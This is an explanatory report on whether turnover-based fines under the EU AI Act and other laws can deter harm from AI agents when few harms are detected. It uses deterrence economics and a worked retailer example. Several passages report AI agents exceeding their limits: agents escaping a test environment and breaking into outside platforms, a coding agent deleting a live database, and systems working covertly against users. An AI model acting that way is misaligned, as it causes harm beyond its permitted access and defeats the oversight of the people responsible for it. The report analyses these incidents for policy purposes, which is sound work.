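# Can turnover-based penalties deter harms from autonomous AI agents when few are detected?

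## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying goods, editing files or running code, with a person approving few of the steps. A turnover-based penalty is a fine whose size or legal maximum is a percentage of a company's annual worldwide sales. Companies that sell or use AI agents can now face such fines. The maximum under the European Union's AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales, whichever is greater, as the law firm VdA notes in its edition of the Act. Under British consumer law, it is 10%. Even fines this large deter a company only to the extent that it expects to pay them, and much of the harm that agents do may never be detected.

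Large companies are taking up agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Most agents that deal with consumers still work within narrow limits, according to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They handle service requests or process refunds, and they often pass a case to a human. Even so, a narrow agent can harm many people, because one that misreads a price list can overcharge every buyer until somebody notices, whereas a shop assistant who makes the same mistake overcharges only the customers at one till.

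How often agents go wrong is hard to establish. Public databases of AI incidents record a harm only once it is public, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, and the cases that surface tend to be dramatic, such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a live database. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered reports from the social network X of AI systems working covertly against their users' wishes, gives two reasons why many users don't report such behaviour. Some do not recognise what they have seen, and professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality. Companies' own records are also incomplete. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. The paper borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure" for offences that never enter the record. These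 gaps are good evidence that the known count is too low, but they do not show by how much, so the rate cannot be calculated from them.

### Agents, providers and deployers

In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the four British regulators that work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) define AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". On their account, a system that only looks things up, such as an assistant that tells a customer the refund rules, is not an agent. An agent would read the complaint, work out whether the rules cover it and send the money. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, say the difference is that the human user sets the goal and the agent determines the means, which can include calling on other software or other agents. Its steps may therefore surprise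 the company that set the goal. In an extreme case, The Times reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two kinds of firm, providers and deployers. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A shop that runs a sales agent on its website is a deployer, but a customer who uses an agent to find cheap flights for a holiday is not. One company can be both, such as a bank that builds an agent, puts its own name on it and uses it to answer customers.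 Academic usage varies, and Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular job, but the Act's definition determines who can be fined under it.

The division matters because providers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them, and deployers, who do know the use, may be unaware of those failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single firm in the chain has a complete picture, and that giving one firm every duty would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control.

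### Turnover, caps and the chance of paying

Turnover is a company's total sales in a year, before subtracting any costs, and is much larger than profit. A retailer that keeps three cents of every euro in sales as profit would need more than two years' profits to pay a fine of 7% of turnover. Worldwide turnover includes sales in countries where the regulator has no power, so a company cannot keep the figure low by selling little in Europe. In most laws of this type, the percentage sets the maximum fine, and actual fines are usually well below it.

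The sanction probability, p, is the chance that a violation ends in a penalty the firm pays. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the firm and prove that the firm broke the law, and then an authority must impose a fine and collect it. The detection probability covers only the first step. Because the chances multiply, p can be low even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, the firm would pay in about one case in three.

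### When leaving out safeguards pays

Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or size of a harm. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) asks firms to test an agent before deploying it, check regularly that it behaves as intended, have a suitably experienced person review its exchanges with customers, and correct its prompts and workflows quickly when something goes wrong. These safeguards cost money, much of it for staff time.

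Economists have a standard way of describing how the threat of a fine bears on such a choice. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey a line of work that runs from Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century to Gary Becker's article of 1968 and the several hundred that followed it. Their model begins with a person who would gain a sum g from a harmful act and who faces a fine f with probability p. The person commits the act if g is greater than p times f. The gain need not be loot. Polinsky and Shavell count "the savings from not investing in some precaution" as a gain, and their example is a firm that does without pollution control equipment. For a firm with an AI agent, with s for the money it saves, the condition becomes:

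**The firm leaves out safeguards if s > p × f.**

The product p × f is the expected penalty, the amount the firm would pay on average if it faced the same situation many times. It can be much smaller than the headline penalty. In 1995 the American tax authorities audited about 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the unpaid sum. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that each dollar of underpayment cost the taxpayer about two cents on average, tax and penalty together, so a taxpayer who thought only of money would have cheated.

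The condition describes a firm that cares only about money and does not mind risk. Real firms can take more or less care than it predicts. A firm that fears a ruinous loss will spend more on care than the expected penalty alone would justify. Bad publicity, lawsuits and orders to compensate customers add to what a firm loses by being caught, and some managers would not let customers come to harm even if it were profitable. But Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on perceived probabilities, and that a rise in enforcement may deter little for a while if people take a year or more to learn of it. Managers who have never heard of a fine over an AI agent may assume that p is close to zero, whatever its true value.

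### Accidents and the choice of care

The phrase "committing a harmful act" fits someone who intends harm better than a firm whose software misbehaves. A company that installs a sales agent decides how much to test it, what to let it do without approval and how closely to watch it, but seldom decides to cheat its customers. From the firm's point of view, the harm is an accident whose likelihood it can influence.

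Polinsky and Shavell handle this case by letting the firm choose an amount x to spend on precautions. The chance of harm, q(x), falls as x rises, and it falls more slowly the more the firm has already spent. A firm that faces a fine f for each harm, with sanction probability p, picks the x that makes its total expected cost as low as possible:

**x + q(x) × p × f**

The firm adds precautions as long as each extra euro spent on them cuts the expected penalty, p × f, by more than a euro. If p × f equals the harm done, the firm takes as much care as society would want, because it weighs the victims' losses as if they were its own. If p × f is smaller than the harm, it takes too little. A fine can therefore influence even a firm that means no harm, because it changes what care is worth to the firm.

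Accidents also raise the question of what should trigger the penalty. A penalty can be harm-based, imposed when damage occurs, or duty-based, imposed when a rule is broken whether or not damage results. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If punishment is certain, a $10 million fine after a rupture and a $1 million fine for using the tank at all give the owner the same incentive on average. The smaller fine is more practical because the owner is more likely to have the money.

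The difference also applies to agents. Suppose that safeguards would cut the chance of a harm from 30% to 10% a year. Under a harm-based penalty, leaving them out adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of harm, so the firm weighs its saving against a fifth of p × f. Under a duty-based penalty for the missing safeguards, it weighs that saving against the whole of p × f. But p may differ between the two, since nobody has a reason to complain about a missing safeguard that has hurt nobody, and an inspector has to look for it.

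Either way, the fine works only through the firm. Regulators already treat the firm as the responsible party. Under the CMA's guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The DRCF considers that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation using it. California applies a similar idea to private lawsuits. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (as published by Public.Law), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

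In economic theory, an employer who faces a fine will pass some of the pressure on to staff by monitoring them, docking their pay or dismissing them. Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no wages to dock and cannot be jailed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that if the authorities punish one agent's account, a new instance can do the same thing again under a new identity. The firm can instead change the agent's instructions, its access to money and data, and the number of actions that need a person's approval, or it can stop using an agent.

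The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that penalties on humans will miss many harms, because AI agents increasingly make decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, in pursuit of goals that differ from their makers' and users'. They propose "A-corps", legal entities that humans own and AI systems run, which could hold property and lose it. An AI system that needed this property for its goals would then have its own reason to obey the law. A-corps are a proposal for future law, and they depend on AI systems responding to the loss of assets much as companies do.

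Reed and colleagues raise a more immediate objection. They doubt that regulation can go on assuming that people foresee and control what autonomous systems do. If a firm cannot tell which precautions would work, a larger fine does not give it that information. Still, a firm can limit an agent without predicting what it will do. For example, a deployer with no idea why its sales agent might misprice an order can still block any price above the published list. The objection is strongest where the useful precautions are unknown, or where only the provider could take them.

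### Deployer A

Deployer A is an invented retailer with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year, and an AI agent handles its online sales. Proper safeguards (tests on sample orders, automatic price checks and staff review of a share of sales) would cost €6 million a year, which Deployer A saves by leaving them out. The agent then overcharges 4 million customers by €5 each, €20 million in all. For simplicity, suppose that the overcharging is certain to happen in a year without the safeguards and would not happen with them. The simple condition, s > p × f, then applies to both harm-based and duty-based penalties.

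The safeguards are worth having because they cost €6 million a year and spare customers a loss of €20 million, a net benefit of €14 million. If the overcharging were only a risk, they would still be worth having as long as its chance in a given year was above 30%, because 30% of €20 million is €6 million. But Deployer A would pay for the safeguards while its customers bear the loss, so without outside pressure it has no financial reason to adopt them.

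One simplification in the example makes fines look more effective. The example counts only the €6 million as Deployer A's gain from being careless, because it assumes that Deployer A neither plans the overcharge nor expects to profit from it when setting its budget. A firm that expected to keep all the money from the overcharge would gain as much as €26 million. If fines fail to deter Deployer A under the example's assumption, they will do worse against a firm that knows what its agent is doing and welcomes the result.

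Whether a turnover-based penalty would persuade Deployer A to spend the €6 million depends first on which statutes set fines by turnover and whether they cover what a sales agent does. It also depends on the two terms on the right of the condition, which are the size a fine must have when authorities punish few violations and the chance that anyone will find an agent's harm, trace it and punish it. Losses of €5 a person need separate treatment because hardly any victim has reason to complain, and so do deployers that can't afford to pay what they owe. Finally, the answer depends on what companies have done as fines have grown, and on whether the money they spend in response goes into safeguards or paperwork.

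## What turnover-based penalties are and when they reach AI agents

If a law set a maximum fine of €1 million for every firm, Deployer A would earn back the maximum in six days at a 3% profit margin. A family shop with the same margin and sales of €2 million would need almost 17 years. A maximum of 3% of turnover would cost either of them about one year's profit, so a legislator can threaten firms of very different sizes with a single rule.

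A fine based on profit would track a firm's ability to pay more closely than one based on sales, but firms can move profit between subsidiaries and years more easily than sales, and a fast-growing firm may have no profit. OpenAI, for example, has run at a loss while its sales have multiplied. In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields reads the AI Act's percentage fine for model providers as a share of the whole group's sales, which would stop a company from shrinking its fine by moving its AI business into a small subsidiary.

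The weakness of this method is that turnover measures the size of the firm, not the harm. If two retailers' agents each overcharge customers by €20 million, the retailer that also owns a hotel chain faces the higher maximum. An authority can correct for this by fining the hotel owner less, since the percentage sets only a cap. But if a small firm's software does great damage, even the maximum fine is small. Some laws therefore set the maximum at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

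### The caps compared

European legislators tied fines to a percentage of turnover in competition law long before they wrote rules for AI. They later did the same in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data, the Digital Services Act (DSA) on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on the largest platforms. Any of these laws could apply to an AI agent's actions.

| Law | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | Conduct of an agent that could lead to a fine | Maximum for Deployer A |
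|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | 10% | Fixing prices with a rival's agent | €200 million |
| DMA | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | Favouring the platform's own products | None, as it covers only designated "gatekeepers" |
| DSA | 6% | Misleading users of an online marketplace | €120 million, if it runs a marketplace |
| GDPR | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | Sending one customer's records to another | €80 million |
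| AI Act, banned practices | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | Manipulating vulnerable customers | €140 million |
| AI Act, most other duties | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Posing as a human | €60 million |
| British consumer law | 10% | Charging more than the advertised price | €200 million |

Deployer A cannot simply add these figures up, because an authority setting a fine under the AI Act must take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same activity.

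Consumer law is the most natural basis for fining the overcharging itself. EU consumer law also has a turnover-based penalty, but it is weaker than Britain's. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned, so sales elsewhere do not count.

### How Article 99 sets a fine

National authorities impose most of the AI Act's fines under Article 99. The article's original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, has three tiers. A firm that engages in a banned practice faces up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A firm that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces up to €7.5 million or 1%.

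For large firms, the maximum fine is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. In the top two tiers, the percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of €35 million, or 17.5% of its turnover.

The authority then chooses an amount under the cap. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. It also considers the firm's size, its market share and any financial benefit it gained or loss it avoided, which would include the €6 million that Deployer A saved on safeguards. A firm can lower its fine by showing that it had technical and organisational measures in place, cooperated, reduced the harm or reported the infringement itself.

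The list does not include how hard the infringement was to discover. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine should be larger when the probability of a sanction is low. To raise a fine for this reason, an authority would have to rely on the list's general clause on other aggravating factors, or on the requirement that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The closest factor on the list is credit for self-reporting, which gives firms a reason to reveal infringements that an inspector might miss.

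Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited sales or assets, face the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for a banned practice is therefore €700,000 instead of €35 million. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small-business definition, but only for the two lower tiers. For a mid-cap with sales of €100 million, the cap for most duties fell from €15 million to €3 million, while the cap for banned practices stayed at €35 million. The rule protects small firms from ruin but also weakens deterrence for those whose agents could cause far more harm than they could pay for.

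### Article 101 and the companies that make the models

Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules for providers of these models through its AI Office. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, whereas under Article 99 intent and negligence are among the factors considered in setting the amount.

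The condition could matter a good deal for agents, because a provider whose model did something nobody had predicted might argue that it was not negligent. The argument would be weaker if the provider had skipped tests that others in the industry run, or had seen the same behaviour before. The more a provider learns about its models, the harder it becomes to plead ignorance, so the rule could penalise providers for looking for problems unless the duty to test is itself enforceable.

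Article 101 also covers a provider that ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine for these is the same 3%, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence from the Commission. Under Article 99, the maximum for misleading a national authority is only 1%.

When it sets a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Most leading Western AI companies signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Article 101 does not limit small firms' fines to the lower of the fixed and turnover-based maximums, so a model provider with sales of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million, though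 the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate.

### Which duties already bind an agent

The AI Act's fines apply to agents through the duties that cover AI systems and models in general, as there is no separate tier of fines for agents. As of December 2026, only some of those duties are in force.

The bans carry the highest fines. The nine practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, both of which a sales or companion agent could commit. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 and is the Act's clearest case of a 7% penalty for missing safeguards. A provider breaks it by building a tool for this purpose, or by marketing a system that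 foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council list filters, refusal training and detection of abuse among the possible measures.

Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or other interactive AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 50 places this duty on the provider, so a shop that buys a ready-made sales agent would usually not be fined if the agent posed as a person.

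The duties for high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications or assess credit, most resemble the safeguards in the Deployer A example. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, and deployers will have to assign competent people to supervise the system and monitor how it works. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

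Even then, systems already on the market will stay outside these duties until their design changes significantly. If one unit of a type and model is lawfully on sale before the deadline, the grace period also covers later units of the same design. An agent that ranks job applicants could go on sale in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. Providers often replace the models underlying their agents, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend heavily on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

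The Omnibus also added a fine for firms that fail to cooperate along the supply chain. When a firm turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that firm the information it needs, and component suppliers must agree in writing on what they will disclose. This duty addresses a problem Reed and colleagues identified, that nobody in the chain knows both the model and its use. The duty is also in the postponed part of the Act.

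Providers of general-purpose models already have duties that the Commission can enforce. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence and loss of human control. However, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

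None of these rules covers the overcharging by Deployer A's agent. Selling goods is not a high-risk use, and the agent charged the wrong price without posing as a person or manipulating anyone. The AI Act's maximum fine for the overcharging is therefore zero, both in 2026 and after 2027. The €140 million in the table would apply only to different conduct by Deployer A.

The AI Act imposes fines for breaches of duty, so a deployer that has met every duty owes no fine under the Act if its agent does damage anyway. Harm counts towards the size of the fine once an authority has found a breach. The ban on manipulation applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which would be hard to show for a loss of €5.

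### Powers other than fines

An authority that finds a dangerous system can act without waiting for a fine to change the firm's conduct. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. For a company that earns most of its money from a few models, losing European customers for several months could cost more than 3% of a year's sales.

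The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. The office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, make a company's promises legally binding and withdraw a system from the market. It can fine these providers for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, and recover the cost of its supervision from those that fail to comply. Its powers lapse five years after an infringement ends, so it cannot punish a harm that stays hidden for longer.

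A company that defies the office also faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a provider with annual sales of €2 billion, that is up to about €274,000 a day. Unlike the fines in the model of deterrence, daily penalties apply to violations the authority already knows about, so p is close to one. They give a firm a strong reason to obey an order, but no reason to take care before anyone has noticed a problem.

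### The first test

The first cases came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The Reuters journalist Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

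The AI Office began by sending requests for information to more than 30 recipients on 1 September, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

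Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had neither announced a formal investigation nor imposed a fine.

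Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October whether the Commission can impose such a penalty. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. Commission officials think the exemption ends once an agent affects people outside the laboratory, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

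The text partly supports each side. The exemption has no exception for tests that go wrong, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was unreleased and internal, which fits the lawyers' reading well. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached a real company's servers. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks from developing them, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The case for exemption is weakest for models already on sale when the company tested them.

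Timing is another obstacle, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the companies could object to a penalty for conduct that had ended before the penalty existed. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment or poor risk assessment had continued into the autumn. Incomplete or misleading answers to its requests would be a separate and more recent infringement.

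The outcome also affects deterrence for other companies. If the exemption covers escapes during testing before release, the expected penalty under the Act for these accidents is zero, whatever the percentage of turnover. Providers would then have only other reasons to contain their test agents, such as reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

### Flat maximums in the United States

American legislators have mostly preferred penalties capped at fixed sums. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document, conceals a serious incident, or does not follow its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

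SB 53 uses turnover only to decide whom its penalties cover. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation never exceeds 0.2% of a developer's revenue. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and Anthropic's at about $4.5 billion. The European cap of 3% would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $135 million for Anthropic, or about 390 and 135 times California's maximum for one violation. Both companies have grown since, and a European fine in 2027 would probably be based on 2026 revenue. A California prosecutor could narrow the gap by proving several violations, but would need to prove hundreds to close it for OpenAI.

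The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in Congress on 24 September 2026, would instead set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. One violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million. The maximum grows for as long as a violation stays hidden, which is an advantage when detection is slow, but the penalty does much less about a brief violation. If an agent escaped on a Friday and was back under control by Monday, its provider would face a penalty of less than $1 million, however much damage the agent had done, unless the bill's regulator could show that safeguards had been missing for months.

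Courts can also act when a statute sets no fine. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, seeking court orders and the surrender of profits. A court order can require particular safeguards, which a fine cannot. Surrender of profits takes back what a firm gained, so on its own it deters only if the firm expects to be caught every time. A firm caught in one case out of five still keeps its profits from the other four.

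## How large a fine must be when few violations are punished

If authorities catch a firm in one case out of five, the penalty in that case must be five times the profit from it to offset the profit from all five. This multiplier of five is 1/p, where p is the sanction probability. The multiplier is 2 when half of all violations end in a penalty, 20 when one in twenty does, and 100 when one in a hundred does.

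### Deriving the multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to Bentham, who stated it in 1789. Its modern form comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the 1968 article that revived the subject. In Becker's simplest case, catching and convicting offenders costs nothing, so the authorities could punish every offence, and the best fine would equal the harm the offence does to other people. A timber company that did €1 million of damage to its neighbours would pay €1 million, so it would log only if the timber was worth more to it than that.

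Real authorities miss many offences, so what counts for the firm is the expected penalty, p × f. The firm gives the victims' loss, h, its full weight only if p × f = h. Dividing both sides by p gives the size of the fine:

**f = h / p**

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) calculates that a $1,000 fine is worth $100 as a deterrent if an offender has a one in ten chance of paying it. An authority that wants to deter a $100 harm at those odds therefore has to threaten a $1,000 fine.

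Polinsky and Shavell show that the rule also holds when a subordinate causes the harm. An employer that faces a fine of h/p (the harm divided by the probability of detection) for harm done by its staff will supervise them as closely as society would want. The same reasoning applies to a firm's control of its AI agent.

A violation harms its victims and also costs the authority money to pursue. To set the fine, Polinsky and Shavell divide each cost by the probability, when that cost arises, that the firm will be fined, and add the results. Suppose Deployer A overcharges customers by €20 million, the authority has a 10% chance of noticing, an investigation costs €1 million, and half of such investigations end in a fine. The chance of a fine is 5% when the customers are overcharged and 50% when the investigation begins, so the fine is €400 million for the customers' loss plus €2 million for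 the investigation. When p is this low, the regulator's own costs add little to the fine.

The formula also assumes that p is constant. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a model of the liability promises that AI providers make to clients, cites Craswell's 1999 result that the simple multiplier is valid only under this condition. In practice, larger harms are often easier to notice. If Deployer A's agent overcharged each customer by €50 instead of €5, the loss would be €200 million, and the extra complaints might raise p from 5% to 50%. The harm would be ten times as large, but the multiplier would fall from 20 to 2, so the right fine would still be €400 million. An authority that kept using the multiplier of 20 would demand €4 billion, twice Deployer A's annual sales.

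### Precautions against accidents

The multiplier also gives the right fine in the accident model, where a firm chooses how much, x, to spend on lowering the chance of harm, q(x). If q′(x) is the change in that chance from one more euro of care, the firm stops adding precautions when

**−q′(x) × p × f = 1**

The cost to society, x + q(x) × h, is lowest when −q′(x) × h = 1. The two conditions give the same amount of care only if p × f = h, which again means a fine of h/p. With a smaller fine, the firm may still buy the most cost-effective precautions.

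### Removing the gain or making the firm bear the harm

If a firm saves s by leaving out safeguards, a fine of s/p removes that gain, while a fine of h/p makes the firm bear the harm. The second fine is larger whenever safeguards cost less than the harm they prevent, as they do for Deployer A.

Suppose that p is 5%, which is lower than the 10% to 25% chance of detection estimated in most of the studies of price-fixing cartels collected in Hylton's *Deterrence and Antitrust Punishment* (2015). Suppose also that the overcharging fell under a law with the AI Act's 3% cap, though the Act itself does not cover it. Deployer A's turnover is €2 billion, so the largest possible fine is €60 million. Even if every authority that caught Deployer A imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be 5% of that, or €3 million, which is less than the €6 million it saves by leaving out the safeguards.

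At this probability, the fine would have to be €120 million, or 6% of turnover, to remove the gain, and €400 million, or 20%, to make Deployer A bear its customers' loss. Britain's consumer-law cap of 10%, which is €200 million for Deployer A, would allow the first fine but only half of the second. A firm that expected to keep the overcharge as well as the saving would gain €26 million, and removing that gain would take a fine of €520 million.

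The right target depends on the conduct. Some violations have no social value, and for these Becker concludes that the fine should be high enough to stop them all. Cartels are the standard example. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, would base cartel fines on the illegal profit, partly because it is easier to estimate than the loss to consumers.

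For an AI agent, the gain is often the harder figure to estimate, because the authority must work out what proper safeguards would have cost. The firm knows this better than any inspector and has reason to understate it. If the safeguards would have cost Deployer A €10 million, a fine of €120 million, worth €6 million on average, would not deter it. A fine of €400 million would deter it for any saving up to €20 million, while still leaving firms free to omit a precaution that cost more than the harm it prevented.

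A fine based on harm also affects how much a firm uses its agent. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to driving. An owner who keeps a car's emissions equipment in order has met the standard and has no reason to drive less, even though the car still pollutes. Similarly, a deployer that had met every oversight duty could hand more of its sales to an agent without accounting for the errors that remained. If it had to pay for harm regardless of its level of care, each extra sale would add to the fines it expected to pay.

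Polinsky and Shavell show that a state that has to pay for inspectors should accept less than full deterrence, making offenders bear slightly less than the whole harm. The extra violations this allows are mostly those whose benefit to the offender nearly equals the damage, so society loses little from them. Deployer A's violation is not of this kind, since it saves €6 million by exposing its customers to a loss of €20 million.

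The choice of target matters more when a firm can buy safeguards one at a time. Suppose Deployer A could first buy automatic price checks, which would cost €1 million and halve the chance of overcharging. Tests on sample orders would cost another €2 million and reduce the chance to 20%, and staff review would cost a further €3 million and remove the risk. The table gives Deployer A's total expected cost, including precautions and penalty, for three sizes of expected penalty.

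| Safeguards bought | Chance of overcharging | Total cost if p × f is €3 million | If p × f is €6 million | If p × f is €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | €3.0 million | €6.0 million | €20.0 million |
| Price checks | 50% | €2.5 million | €4.0 million | €11.0 million |
| Price checks and tests | 20% | €3.6 million | €4.2 million | €7.0 million |
| All | 0% | €6.0 million | €6.0 million | €6.0 million |

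With the 3% cap (p × f of €3 million), Deployer A buys only the price checks. It makes the same choice at €6 million, an expected penalty equal to its total saving, and its customers still face a 50% chance of being overcharged. It buys every safeguard only when it expects to bear the full harm of €20 million. A duty-based fine could achieve the same result with an expected penalty just above €6 million if any missing safeguard led to the same penalty, because buying only some safeguards would not reduce the expected penalty. The authority would then have to know which safeguards to require.

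### The critical probability

An authority that cannot raise its fines can ask how often it would have to impose them. The critical probability is the lowest p at which leaving out safeguards stops paying, and for an all-or-nothing choice it is s/f. Dividing both figures by turnover changes nothing in the ratio, which gives a form that applies to firms of any size:

**critical probability = saving as a share of turnover ÷ fine as a share of turnover**

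Deployer A saves 0.3% of its turnover. With a fine at the 3% cap, the critical probability is 10%, so authorities would have to find, prove and punish one case in ten. If the fine were only a fifth of the cap (€12 million, or 0.6% of turnover), the critical probability would be 50%.

| Saving as a share of turnover | Fine of 0.6% | Fine of 3% | Fine of 7% | Fine of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 3% | 1.4% | 1% |
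| 0.3% (Deployer A) | 50% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| 1% | No probability is enough | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| 5% | No probability is enough | No probability is enough | 71% | 50% |

If a firm saves more by breaking the rules than it would be fined, it profits from the violation even if the authorities catch it every time. This is unlikely for a retailer whose agent needs only a few checks. It is more plausible for a company that earns most of its revenue from AI models, if proper testing would delay a release for months.

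Large firms with small AI projects are at the opposite extreme. A retailer with sales of €40 billion that ran the same agent would save 0.015% of turnover by omitting the €6 million of safeguards. A fine at the 3% cap would be €1.2 billion, so the critical probability would be 0.5%. Turnover-based penalties therefore deter most strongly where safeguards cost very little relative to the firm's turnover, provided that authorities are willing to fine a very large firm far more than a mid-sized one for the same fault.

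Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. With a 5% chance each year, Deployer A would be 40% likely to face a fine within ten years. But its savings from going without safeguards would also grow. If it bought the safeguards only after its first fine, it would on average save about €48 million over the ten years and pay about €24 million in fines at the cap, the same two-to-one ratio as for a single year. Repeated violations strengthen deterrence only if the fine grows with the length of the violation, or if earlier violations make later ones easier to find.

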